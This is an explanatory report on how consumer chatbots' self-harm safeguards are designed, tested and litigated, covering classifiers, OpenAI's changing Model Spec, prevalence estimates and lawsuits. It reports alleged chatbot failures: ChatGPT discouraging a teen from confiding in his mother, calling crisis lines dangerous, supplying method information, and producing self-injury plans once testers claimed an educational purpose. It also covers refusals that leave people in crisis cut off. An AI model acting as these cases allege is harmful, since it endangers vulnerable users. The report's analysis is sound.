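# Self-harm safeguards in consumer chatbots: how they are built, tested before release and judged in court

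## What the safeguards are for and how many people they concern

A consumer chatbot is a program that talks with the public using a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Most conversations with them are about ordinary things, but in some, a person writes that they want to die or have been hurting themselves. Self-harm safeguards, also called guardrails, are the parts of the product meant to prevent a harmful reply to such a person or to get them help.

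Those two aims can conflict. A chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a telephone number will not give out dangerous instructions, but it also leaves someone alone at a bad moment. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argue that cutting a person off in a crisis may itself be harmful.

### How a chat product is put together

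The model is the central part. Its developer first trains it on a broad range of text, then puts it through post-training, which shapes how it answers people. In a December 2025 account of Claude's safeguards, Anthropic describes one method, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises answering and is rewarded for answers that fit what human raters preferred or what the company thinks Claude's character should be. What the model learns this way carries over into every product that uses it.

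A chatbot has parts outside the model that the developer can change without retraining anything. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and Anthropic's includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads a message or conversation and labels it. On Claude's website, a classifier looks for possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) and for fiction about suicide. When it finds either, a banner appears with a way to reach a person, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada or the Samaritans in Britain. Other classifiers block content. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, some material the company meant to block got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

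The outermost part is the app, with its accounts, age settings and memory of earlier chats. It can also involve other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative as a contact. If automated monitoring flags a conversation about self-harm, trained staff review it. If they see a serious concern, the contact receives a short notice that contains none of the chat.

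Much of the protection comes from these outer layers. Developers also sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), a direct connection with no chat app around it. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put the same 30 questions about suicide to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, a hundred times each by both routes (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). On the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the consumer websites. The gap across all 30 questions was smaller, 77.4% against 62.2%, and Gemini answered directly slightly more often through its website.

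The overall rates are not a good measure of safety, because a direct answer is not always a bad one. The researchers also counted a reply as direct if it gave a helpline number to someone pleading for advice about suicidal thoughts. The gap on the most dangerous questions is harder to dismiss. It matters because other companies build on the API. For example, a child might tell a video game character about wanting to die, and the game's maker may have added no safeguard. The researchers tested the API without a system prompt, so an app with careful instructions would probably fall between the two rates.

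### The kinds of chatbot, and why people confide in them

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose assistants. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, are designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user, often as a fictional character. The stated purpose of mental-health apps such as Woebot and Wysa is psychological support. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), as of May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder.

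Character.AI, the largest of the character platforms, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, while ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by that December. Companion products matter more than this comparison suggests, because they are popular with teenagers and tend by design to agree with the user. Still, most people who talk to a chatbot about their distress use a general assistant. These categories describe how companies sell the products better than how people use them. An October 2025 survey cited in the same paper found that 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental-health support at least once a week.

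A shortage of care seems to be only part of why people turn to AI about their mental health. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI and mental health, then surveyed 202 people with recent mental-health problems. Most often, these people had turned to AI because they feared that telling another person would burden someone they loved, expose them to judgment, or set off consequences they could not control.

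In the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, feeling like a burden and feeling that one doesn't belong can together produce a wish to die. So the belief that keeps a person from confiding in a relative, that they are a burden, is also one a chatbot ought to notice. The chatbot has to respond carefully, because a user who chose it to avoid consequences may stop talking if it seems about to cause some.

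### The gradations of risk

"Suicidal" covers a range of states, and clinicians separate them because they call for different help.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Non-suicidal self-injury | Hurting oneself on purpose without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain |
| Passive ideation | Wishing to be dead, without any thought of bringing it about |
| Active ideation | Thinking about killing oneself |
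| Plan | Having begun to settle how, when or where |
| Intent | Meaning to act on the thoughts |
| Preparatory behaviour | Taking steps towards an attempt |
| Attempt | Harming oneself with at least some intention of dying |

Clinicians often judge which state someone is in with a structured interview, most notably the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives providers a common vocabulary. People do not move through the states in order. Someone can come close to a crisis and back away within one conversation, so a label assigned at the tenth message may be wrong by the thirtieth.

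Non-suicidal self-injury needs different handling from suicidal thoughts. Dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for both problems, teaches people who injure themselves other ways to get through intense emotion, such as paced breathing. For suicidal thoughts, a therapist may instead work with the patient on a written safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to call and steps to put dangerous means out of reach. A chatbot that treats every mention of self-injury as a suicide emergency offers the wrong help. It should still take self-injury seriously, because past self-injury and past suicide attempts are the most reliable signs of later risk. Most chatbots have no record of that history unless the user volunteers it.

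Even trained people find the levels hard to tell apart. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots in simulated mental-health conversations, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts. Any two of them chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, against 83.9% for self-harm. They agreed 98.8% of the time on whether the chatbot had shown sound clinical judgement about the suicide risk. The exact level probably matters somewhat less than it appears, because clinicians who disagree about it still recognise a good response, but agreement is also easy to reach on a measure where the 125 model configurations in the benchmark averaged 99.8 out of 100. Either way, a safeguard that responds properly only when it has identified the exact level relies on a distinction that clinicians themselves often draw differently.

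The level does not predict who will die either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot can reasonably aim to recognise that a person is in trouble and respond well to what they have said.

### How many people

The best figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published on 27 October 2025. It estimates that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post gives no total number of users, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT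 about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. The arithmetic is short:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The weekly figure of 1.2 million counts only people near the severe end of the table above who were explicit. It would presumably exclude someone who wrote that they wished they would not wake up tomorrow without mentioning a plan. OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. This measure is broader, but it counts messages, and nobody outside the company can convert it into a number of people. The number of users with suicidal thoughts of any kind is therefore unknown, but must be larger than 1.2 million. Weekly figures also can't be added together to get a yearly total, because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

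In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users (560,000 people at the same user total) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

All of these are estimates of rare events, which are hard to count accurately. If 150 in every 100,000 users are at risk, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 149 people who are at risk and about 999 who are not. Roughly seven in eight of its alerts will be false. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods do. It does not give the classifier's error rates or say whether it corrected the 0.15% estimate for them.

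The estimate depends even more on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. It identified a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem in 0.21% of them, and any mental-health content in 4.90%, 23 times as many. The higher figure is unreliable because, in a validation sample, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that had nothing to do with mental health. The same error rate across the whole collection could account for most of the 4.90%. Neither figure measures suicide risk, but the difference between them shows why comparing companies' percentages requires checking what each company counted.

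Newer figures are scarce. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million but gave no new share at risk. If the old share still held, about 1.35 million people would be at risk each week. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI figures on teenagers, but these cover time spent. Anthropic's account of its safeguards gives test scores but no share of users, and Google had released no comparable number for Gemini as of May 2026.

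Researchers who want an industry-wide total have therefore had to apply OpenAI's percentage to other companies' chatbots. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* does this for the United States and estimates that users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 12 million conversations in 2025, up from 4 million in 2024. This is a reasonable rough estimate. The paper also estimates that in 4 million of the 2025 conversations the chatbot encouraged the user's thoughts or failed to discourage them. This second estimate is much weaker because it uses failure rates from test conversations that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty, and OpenAI states that those rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true number is probably a good deal lower.

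The figure of 0.15% a week is not surprising given how common suicide and suicidal thoughts are. In a 2023 national survey cited in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide. More than 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, or about 14,000 a week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million ChatGPT users in OpenAI's estimate, they would make up little more than 1% of that group. Nearly everyone a safeguard responds to will survive the week, and its value to them depends on whether the reply helps.

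### How the subject came to attention

Deaths and lawsuits made this a public matter. In an early case, a Belgian man died in March 2023 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and more families sued the company that November. OpenAI reported that by the end of February 2026 a California court had coordinated some of the ChatGPT cases into a single proceeding. In March, Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google over Gemini. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) covers the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. Other cases concern users who killed someone else.

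This raises three questions: what the product should do when a person at risk writes to it, how its maker can check before release that it does so, and who is responsible when it fails. The last depends heavily on the other two, since a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs some idea of what a careful company would have built and tested.

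## Deciding how the chatbot should respond to a person at risk

A chatbot's developer has to write down what a good response to a suicidal user is before anyone can test whether the chatbot gives one. The people who prepare training data work from that definition, and testers can score replies against it.

Developers have three main options. The chatbot can refuse and end the exchange. It can show only a fixed crisis message, usually with a helpline number. Or it can stay in the conversation, ask about the risk, support the person and direct them to human help. All sides agree that a chatbot should not explain suicide methods to a person at risk, but they disagree about what it should do after declining.

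### The case for staying in the conversation

Clinical practice mostly favours continuing the conversation. Crisis lines often use a framework called QPR (question, persuade, refer), which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as the mental-health counterpart of CPR. It trains members of the public to ask someone directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. One person they consulted suggested treating chatbots as the equivalent of these trained "gatekeepers" instead of as emergency services. That seems a sensible standard, since it requires only what ordinary people can learn to do. A bare refusal includes none of the three steps, and a fixed crisis message includes only the referral.

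In a "warm handoff", a provider personally connects a patient with the next provider. Research that Saltz and Leibowicz cite found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Showing a telephone number on a screen is much closer to an electronic referral than to a warm handoff.

One argument against refusal is that it harms people by discouraging them from seeking help. By some counts, more than half of people with mental-health conditions never seek treatment. To get treatment, a person has to recognise the problem, tell someone, get a referral and find care they can use, and people drop out at each stage. A message to a chatbot may be the first time they have told anyone. If the chatbot replies that it can't help with that, they may conclude that telling people ends conversations, and not try again.

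*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. In the benchmark's 718 conversations, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and decided what a good reply must do. They wanted the reply to recognise the crisis, show compassion, calm the situation and name specific resources without moralising. The models tested were better at withholding harmful content than at doing these things.

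This is better evidence of what clinicians want than of what works. The researchers supplied the list of dimensions in advance, and the list assumed that the chatbot would reply substantively, so a high score isn't evidence that engagement leads to fewer deaths than refusal. The handoff research was about human services. Neither compares people whom a chatbot refused to talk to with similar people who had a conversation with one.

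### The case against a sympathetic chatbot

The opposing worry is that people in distress will confide in a sympathetic chatbot and never tell anyone else. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT advised their son against opening up to his mother, and that his use grew from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours a day by March 2025.

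Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. Her mother alleges in a *Complaint* against OpenAI that GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, offered to be the person who would sit with Alice in the dark. When Alice said she didn't want to call a crisis line, it allegedly agreed with her and said such lines could be "downright dangerous".

Lawyers selected these exchanges from long chat histories, so the exchanges can't show how often such replies occur. One would also expect someone whose crisis was getting worse to use the chatbot more, whatever it did. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests in October 2025. Companies also have a commercial reason to get this wrong. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a product team may have goals that conflict with what is safest for the user, such as keeping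 a conversation going or being liked.

Some clinicians also want a much shorter reply. The Raines' complaint cites an open letter of September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended an immediate message whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. In it, the chatbot would say that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to the 988 line. In their original lawsuit, the family went further and asked that ChatGPT automatically end conversations when suicide or self-harm methods came up, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

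The case for continuing the conversation is strongest when a person first discloses suicidal thoughts and weakest after months of disclosures. A rule can account for this by letting the chatbot keep talking while requiring it to keep trying to involve other people. Even the Carrier complaint gives some support to this approach. In it, Alice's mother describes ChatGPT's reply to her daughter in March 2024 as appropriate. Alice had asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT suggested a trusted person, a helpline, therapy and a safety plan.

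### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's rules are the most fully published, and they have moved from refusal towards engagement. The earliest version, a set of guidelines for training ChatGPT dated July 2022, classed content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm as inappropriate and called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The Raines' complaint reproduces the page. Long before the lawsuit, Fortune (2023) described guidelines of the same date that also included an instruction to decline requests for inappropriate content.

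On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published the first draft of a broader rulebook, the Model Spec (titled *Large Language Model Spec* in an online copy). Under the draft, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". This was a rule, which neither developers nor users could override. In the sample answer to a question about methods, the assistant refused and then offered support. The draft also set defaults for ordinary behaviour. For mental health, the assistant was to give people space to feel heard and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation".

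OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* (2025) on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam Raine's death. The revised document's general principles included a commitment to maximise users' autonomy where safe and feasible. It did not list self-harm as disallowed content, and put its guidance on the subject under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. It kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, and changed the instruction about leaving the conversation from "should not" to "should never".

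The 27 October revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) put the ban at "root" level, the highest, which no developer or user instruction can override. It covers people who never mention suicide outright but whose words and circumstances strongly suggest danger. It also added guidance on delusions and mania, and a section against encouraging isolation or reliance on the assistant.

The assistant must still "never change or quit the conversation" about mental health, but this instruction has only user-level authority, so a developer or user can explicitly override it. A company building an app on an OpenAI model could instruct the assistant to stop and hand the user over to a person.

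In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. OpenAI revises the document often, so any quotation from it needs a date. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) still described it as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". The October version also includes a warning that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

### Did the changes weaken protection?

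The Raines' *News Alert* (2025), a summary of their amended complaint, describes this history as a move from "refuse" to "engage" in which OpenAI removed safeguards twice to increase use. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". They are right about the direction of the change, but some of their specific claims go further than the documents support.

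The 2022 guidelines concerned requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Someone who writes that they want to die has not requested such content. The first alleged removal depends on reading the guidelines more broadly, as a ban on any discussion of suicide. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have followed such a ban, since it gave Alice Carrier her list of suggestions in March 2024, when, on the Raines' account, the 2022 guidelines were still in force.

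The *News Alert* also treats staying in the conversation as the primary instruction of May 2024 and the ban on encouraging self-harm as secondary. The draft ranked them in the opposite order and put the ban among the rules that nobody could override. OpenAI said in the draft that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from existing training material. So its publication date alone doesn't establish which instructions shaped GPT-4o.

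The family reasonably objects that self-harm was missing from the February 2025 list of disallowed subjects, which included some less dangerous ones. The *News Alert* says this downgraded the ban to mere care, but the complaint itself acknowledges that the ban was still there.

A better argument for the Raines is that a chatbot that is never allowed to end a conversation has to apply the ban correctly in every message, possibly for months, whereas a hard stop doesn't depend on its judgement holding up that long. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. If so, at least the method information would have broken every version of the rules, so the immediate failure was that the product didn't follow them, though the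 duty to continue the conversation may have given it many more chances to fail.

OpenAI has said little in public about the rule changes. *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the company declined to comment on the specifics and said it continuously refines its systems. Its November 2025 court filing focused on the cause of death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms of use and deliberately working around its safety filters.

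The figure of 100 referrals is evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly offered help, as the rules required, but it also suggests that the referrals weren't working. Neither the February nor the October text gives the model a different step to take when repeated referrals don't work.

### The rules at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's position is close to OpenAI's. It says Claude should respond to suicidal thoughts with care and compassion and point the person towards a helpline, a professional, or trusted friends or family. The company states explicitly that Claude does not replace professional care. Users must be 18 or over, so Anthropic's published approach is written for adults.

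For Google and Meta, the best comparison is Saltz and Leibowicz's, which covers public policies as of February 2026. Either company may have changed its policies since. Google's rules for Gemini were the most restrictive of those compared. When a prompt had a high probability of concerning suicide or self-harm, Gemini was to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. This fixed-message option is predictable, but it depends on accurate detection. It cuts off a grieving person who is flagged by mistake and does not protect a suicidal person whom the system misses.

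Meta's published rules for its Llama models were mostly for developers. The company supplies Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, so that developers can block replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. Its acceptable use policy also prohibits using the models for those purposes. But developers decide whether to use Llama Guard and what to show the user when a reply is blocked, so two apps built on the same Llama model could treat the same person quite differently.

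### Hard cases

*Requests for method information* are easy to handle when the intent is plain. OpenAI wants the model to decline, express concern and offer help. In a harder example from the October text, a user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item. OpenAI wants the model to respond to the danger instead of the shopping question. This will sometimes offend someone who only wanted to buy the item, but that is a minor harm compared with missing a person at risk.

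A chatbot could often find out whether a question is about suicide by asking. But OpenAI's rules on illicit requests forbid the model to ask about intent in order to decide whether to comply, and the Raines allege that a similar instruction kept ChatGPT from finding out. The prohibition makes sense because a user can give whatever answer gets them the information. Asking how the person is doing avoids this problem if the answer changes only the support they get. Developers also shouldn't forbid every mention of means of self-harm, because a chatbot that must drop the subject can't help anyone with the part of a safety plan that deals with means.

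*Fiction and school work* are legitimate reasons to write about suicide, but users can also give them as excuses. Fortune (2025) describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour, but it produced detailed plans, including for self-injury, once they claimed an educational purpose. The study was not published in a peer-reviewed journal, and the group set out to find failures, so the test doesn't show how often they happen. It does show that a user's stated purpose is a poor basis for a rule. A chatbot can help a novelist with a character's despair, or a student with the causes of suicide, without supplying instructions that would work in real life. If a user has spoken of wanting to die, the chatbot should still take that into account when the user says the next question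 is for a story.

*Users under 18* raise the question of who else should learn what they disclose. OpenAI's principles, which the American Psychological Association reviewed in an early draft, call for treating teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension, and for extra care over self-harm, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Promising a 14-year-old secrecy may keep a parent from learning something vital, but threatening to tell may end the disclosure. The most honest course is to explain early what the product might share, and to help the teenager choose an adult to talk to. All of this assumes the product knows the user's age. Saltz and Leibowicz note that teenagers can often misstate it, so some of the protection has to apply to everyone.

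*Bereaved people* write about death, and sometimes about suicide, without being in danger. None of OpenAI's sample replies on self-harm concerns grief. An example in the Raines' complaint shows how hard these messages are to judge. In late 2024, Adam wrote that he felt nothing after his grandmother and his dog had died. ChatGPT explained that numbness can follow a loss and offered to talk more or help him find ways to remember them. His parents present this as part of how the product drew him in. The reply would be decent for most grieving people, but it lacked a question about how he was otherwise and whether anyone else knew how he felt.

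*Users who reject hotlines* often have a reason, such as fear that a call will bring the police or an involuntary hospital stay. Hotlines do sometimes call emergency services when they judge the danger to be imminent, so a chatbot shouldn't promise otherwise. It also shouldn't repeat the number in every message, or agree that crisis lines are dangerous, as GPT-4o allegedly did with Alice Carrier. It can accept the objection and suggest contacting someone else, such as a friend, a doctor or a relative who could come over, while being clear that emergency help is still the right choice if the person is about to act.

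*Lawful assisted dying* fits the written rules least well. Canada, the Netherlands and several US states allow it under medical supervision, and a terminally ill person may reasonably want to know who qualifies and how to apply. OpenAI's section on self-harm has no separate rule for it. A workable approach is to treat these questions like other medical and legal ones, where OpenAI wants the model to give information and leave definitive advice to a professional. The chatbot can explain the law and suggest that the person talk to their doctor, but it should not name drugs or doses. If the person seems to be asking because they feel like a burden, the chatbot should respond to that as well.

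### One message under each policy

Suppose an American adult writes, "Since my brother died I can't see why I'm still here. Please don't send me a hotline number." The replies below are invented examples based on each policy's published wording or on a description of it.

| Policy | Likely reply |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, as the Raines read them | "I can't answer that." |
| The clinicians' open letter | "I'm not a person, and you need more support than I can give. Please contact someone you trust, or call or text 988." |
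| OpenAI, October 2025 | "I'm so sorry about your brother. It took courage to write this. Is there someone who could be with you tonight? I know you don't want a hotline, but if you might hurt yourself, please call 988 or emergency services. I'd like to hear about him, if you want to tell me." |
| Anthropic | A similar reply that points to a friend, relative or professional. The crisis banner may appear as well, despite the request. |
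| Google, as of February 2026 | If the system flags the message, crisis resources and no further conversation. If it doesn't, an ordinary reply. |
| Meta's Llama, as of February 2026 | Whatever the app's developer has set up, which could be a block, a banner or the model's own reply. |

Someone trained in QPR would probably start by asking, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", a question missing from OpenAI's published samples on suicide. The message could come from a grieving person who has no wish to die and may mostly need company, or from a person who has already made a plan and needs someone with them tonight.

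## Building the safeguards layer by layer

A written policy protects users only once engineers build it into the product, and no single component is enough. Training shapes what the chatbot writes but doesn't bring another person into the conversation, while a classifier can detect danger but relies on something else to act on what it finds. Developers therefore use several layers so that one can catch what another misses. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons, but several depend on the same detection system and can fail together.

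### Training and standing instructions

Post-training matters most because it affects every reply, even when no other safeguard has detected a problem. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support. For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, it wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations and worked with more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies to sample messages, and others rated different models' answers. OpenAI reported that, in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

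So nearly half the bad answers remained, though the conversations were chosen to be hard. Part of the difficulty is that clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, which limits how precisely a model can be trained to tell good replies from bad ones.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions. Instead of refusing outright, the model helps as much as it safely can, perhaps with a general answer that omits dangerous detail. This should reduce unnecessary refusals, but the model has to determine how much detail is safe. Anthropic and Google also train their models for these conversations. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, write that Google designs Gemini's responses to encourage people to seek help without validating urges to self-harm.

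Developers can change a system prompt faster than they can retrain a model. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for Claude's website. OpenAI's teen mode, launched in August 2026, also relies partly on instructions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an October 2026 review from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes the mode as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, with no separate model. Such instructions apply only in the app that contains them, and the model may not follow them consistently.

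### Classifiers and what a flag is worth

Developers can run a classifier on the user's messages, the model's reply or a whole conversation. ChatGPT has classifiers to block replies that go against its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. The classifier on Claude's website runs on conversations and, under Anthropic's published protocol, also detects users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. Gemini has some means of recognising a potential crisis, but Jones Bell and Richardson do not explain how it works.

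Checking one message at a time takes little compute, but it misses danger that emerges only when several harmless-looking messages are read together. Checking the whole conversation can catch that danger but requires processing far more text. Some early systems were cruder than either. Character.AI responded to the Setzer case with a pop-up triggered by keywords about suicide or self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. A keyword list misses anyone who writes indirectly and flags song lyrics that contain the listed words.

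False alarms, which make rare events hard to count, also limit what a product can do when a classifier flags someone. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the users at risk in a given week (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are only illustrative. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% are at risk still holds, the classifier would sort each billion users like this:

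| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425,000 | 9,985,000 |
| Not flagged | 75,000 | 988,515,000 |

The share of flags that are right is:

(0.0015 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0015 × 0.95 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.125, or one in eight.

Better sensitivity would hardly improve this. Even if a classifier caught everyone at risk, only 13% of its flags would be right, because the false alarms come from the much larger group who are not at risk. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall to about 0.016%, or one user in 6,300. A developer can lower the rate by requiring more certainty before the system flags anyone, but the system then misses more of the people who need help.

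The same classifier would do worse on single messages. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% of messages, only about one in 22 flags would be correct. Because these messages are so rare, overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines cite OpenAI documentation that gives its moderation tool an accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm content. If accuracy means the share of all messages labelled correctly, a tool that never flagged anything would score 99.95%.

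Seven of every eight flags are wrong, but some of the people wrongly flagged will have milder suicidal thoughts, which the 0.15% figure excludes, and may welcome a helpline number. Still, a flag this unreliable should automatically trigger only responses that do little harm when it is wrong, such as showing a helpline link, and not responses such as phoning the user's mother or closing the account.

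Staff can't realistically check every flag either. At five minutes each, the 11.4 million weekly flags in the table would occupy about 24,000 full-time reviewers. A second model could screen the flags first. If it kept 95% of the true cases and removed 80% of the false alarms, two in five of the remaining flags would be correct, but more than 3 million a week would still need review. Reviewers can see only the cases that software ranks as most serious, so many people at risk will never have their cases reviewed.

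### Banners and a change of model

Crisis banners and hotline links are the most common automatic response, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have them. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That is the right choice for a message the user can dismiss. Claude's banner also links to a free tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a safety plan in about five minutes. After the banner appears, it does not return for about two hours, so someone who gets worse in that time depends on Claude's own replies.

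Google took a different approach in April 2026, when it introduced a card for Gemini that lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis line with one touch. The option stays available for the rest of the conversation. This suggests that Gemini now continues the conversation after showing the resources, which would be a change from the policy Saltz and Leibowicz described in February.

A crisis hotline referral helps only if the chatbot gives it and the person uses it. Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing Google over his son's death, and Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. After ChatGPT's teen mode launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers thought were warranted.

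Changing which model answers is another response that does little harm when the flag is wrong. OpenAI announced this approach in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). When the system detects acute distress, it switches the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user picked. Reasoning models work through the context before replying, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better. By late October 2025, the company had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. Routing protects people who prefer an older, more agreeable model, but only if the detector catches their distress. Anthropic and Google mention no equivalent in their accounts of their self-harm safeguards.

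### Age checks and parental controls

To apply stricter rules to teenagers, a chatbot has to identify them. ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics, the hours of use and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the system predicts that someone is under 18, it applies the teen protections automatically. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can remove them by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

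When the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager gets the adult product, whereas the opposite error is an inconvenience for an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. The accounts never switched to teen mode, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A set of test accounts can't establish an error rate, but a plain statement of age should be the easiest signal to detect. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised to automatically place users who state an age between 13 and 17 in the teen experience, though it may have meant only the age they give at registration.

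Other companies exclude minors from all or part of the product. Claude is for adults only. If someone mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it if the review confirms that the user is a minor. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce its own age checks (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. A ban removes the risk of months-long conversations for minors the age check identifies, but those it misses can still use a companion chatbot meant for adults.

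The Raines asked in their suit for mandatory age verification and parental consent, according to the Los Angeles Times. ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, are voluntary. A parent and teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours or turn off features such as voice and saved memories. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* states that parents cannot read the conversations, and that either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is told if the teenager does.

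### Alerts and the people who review them

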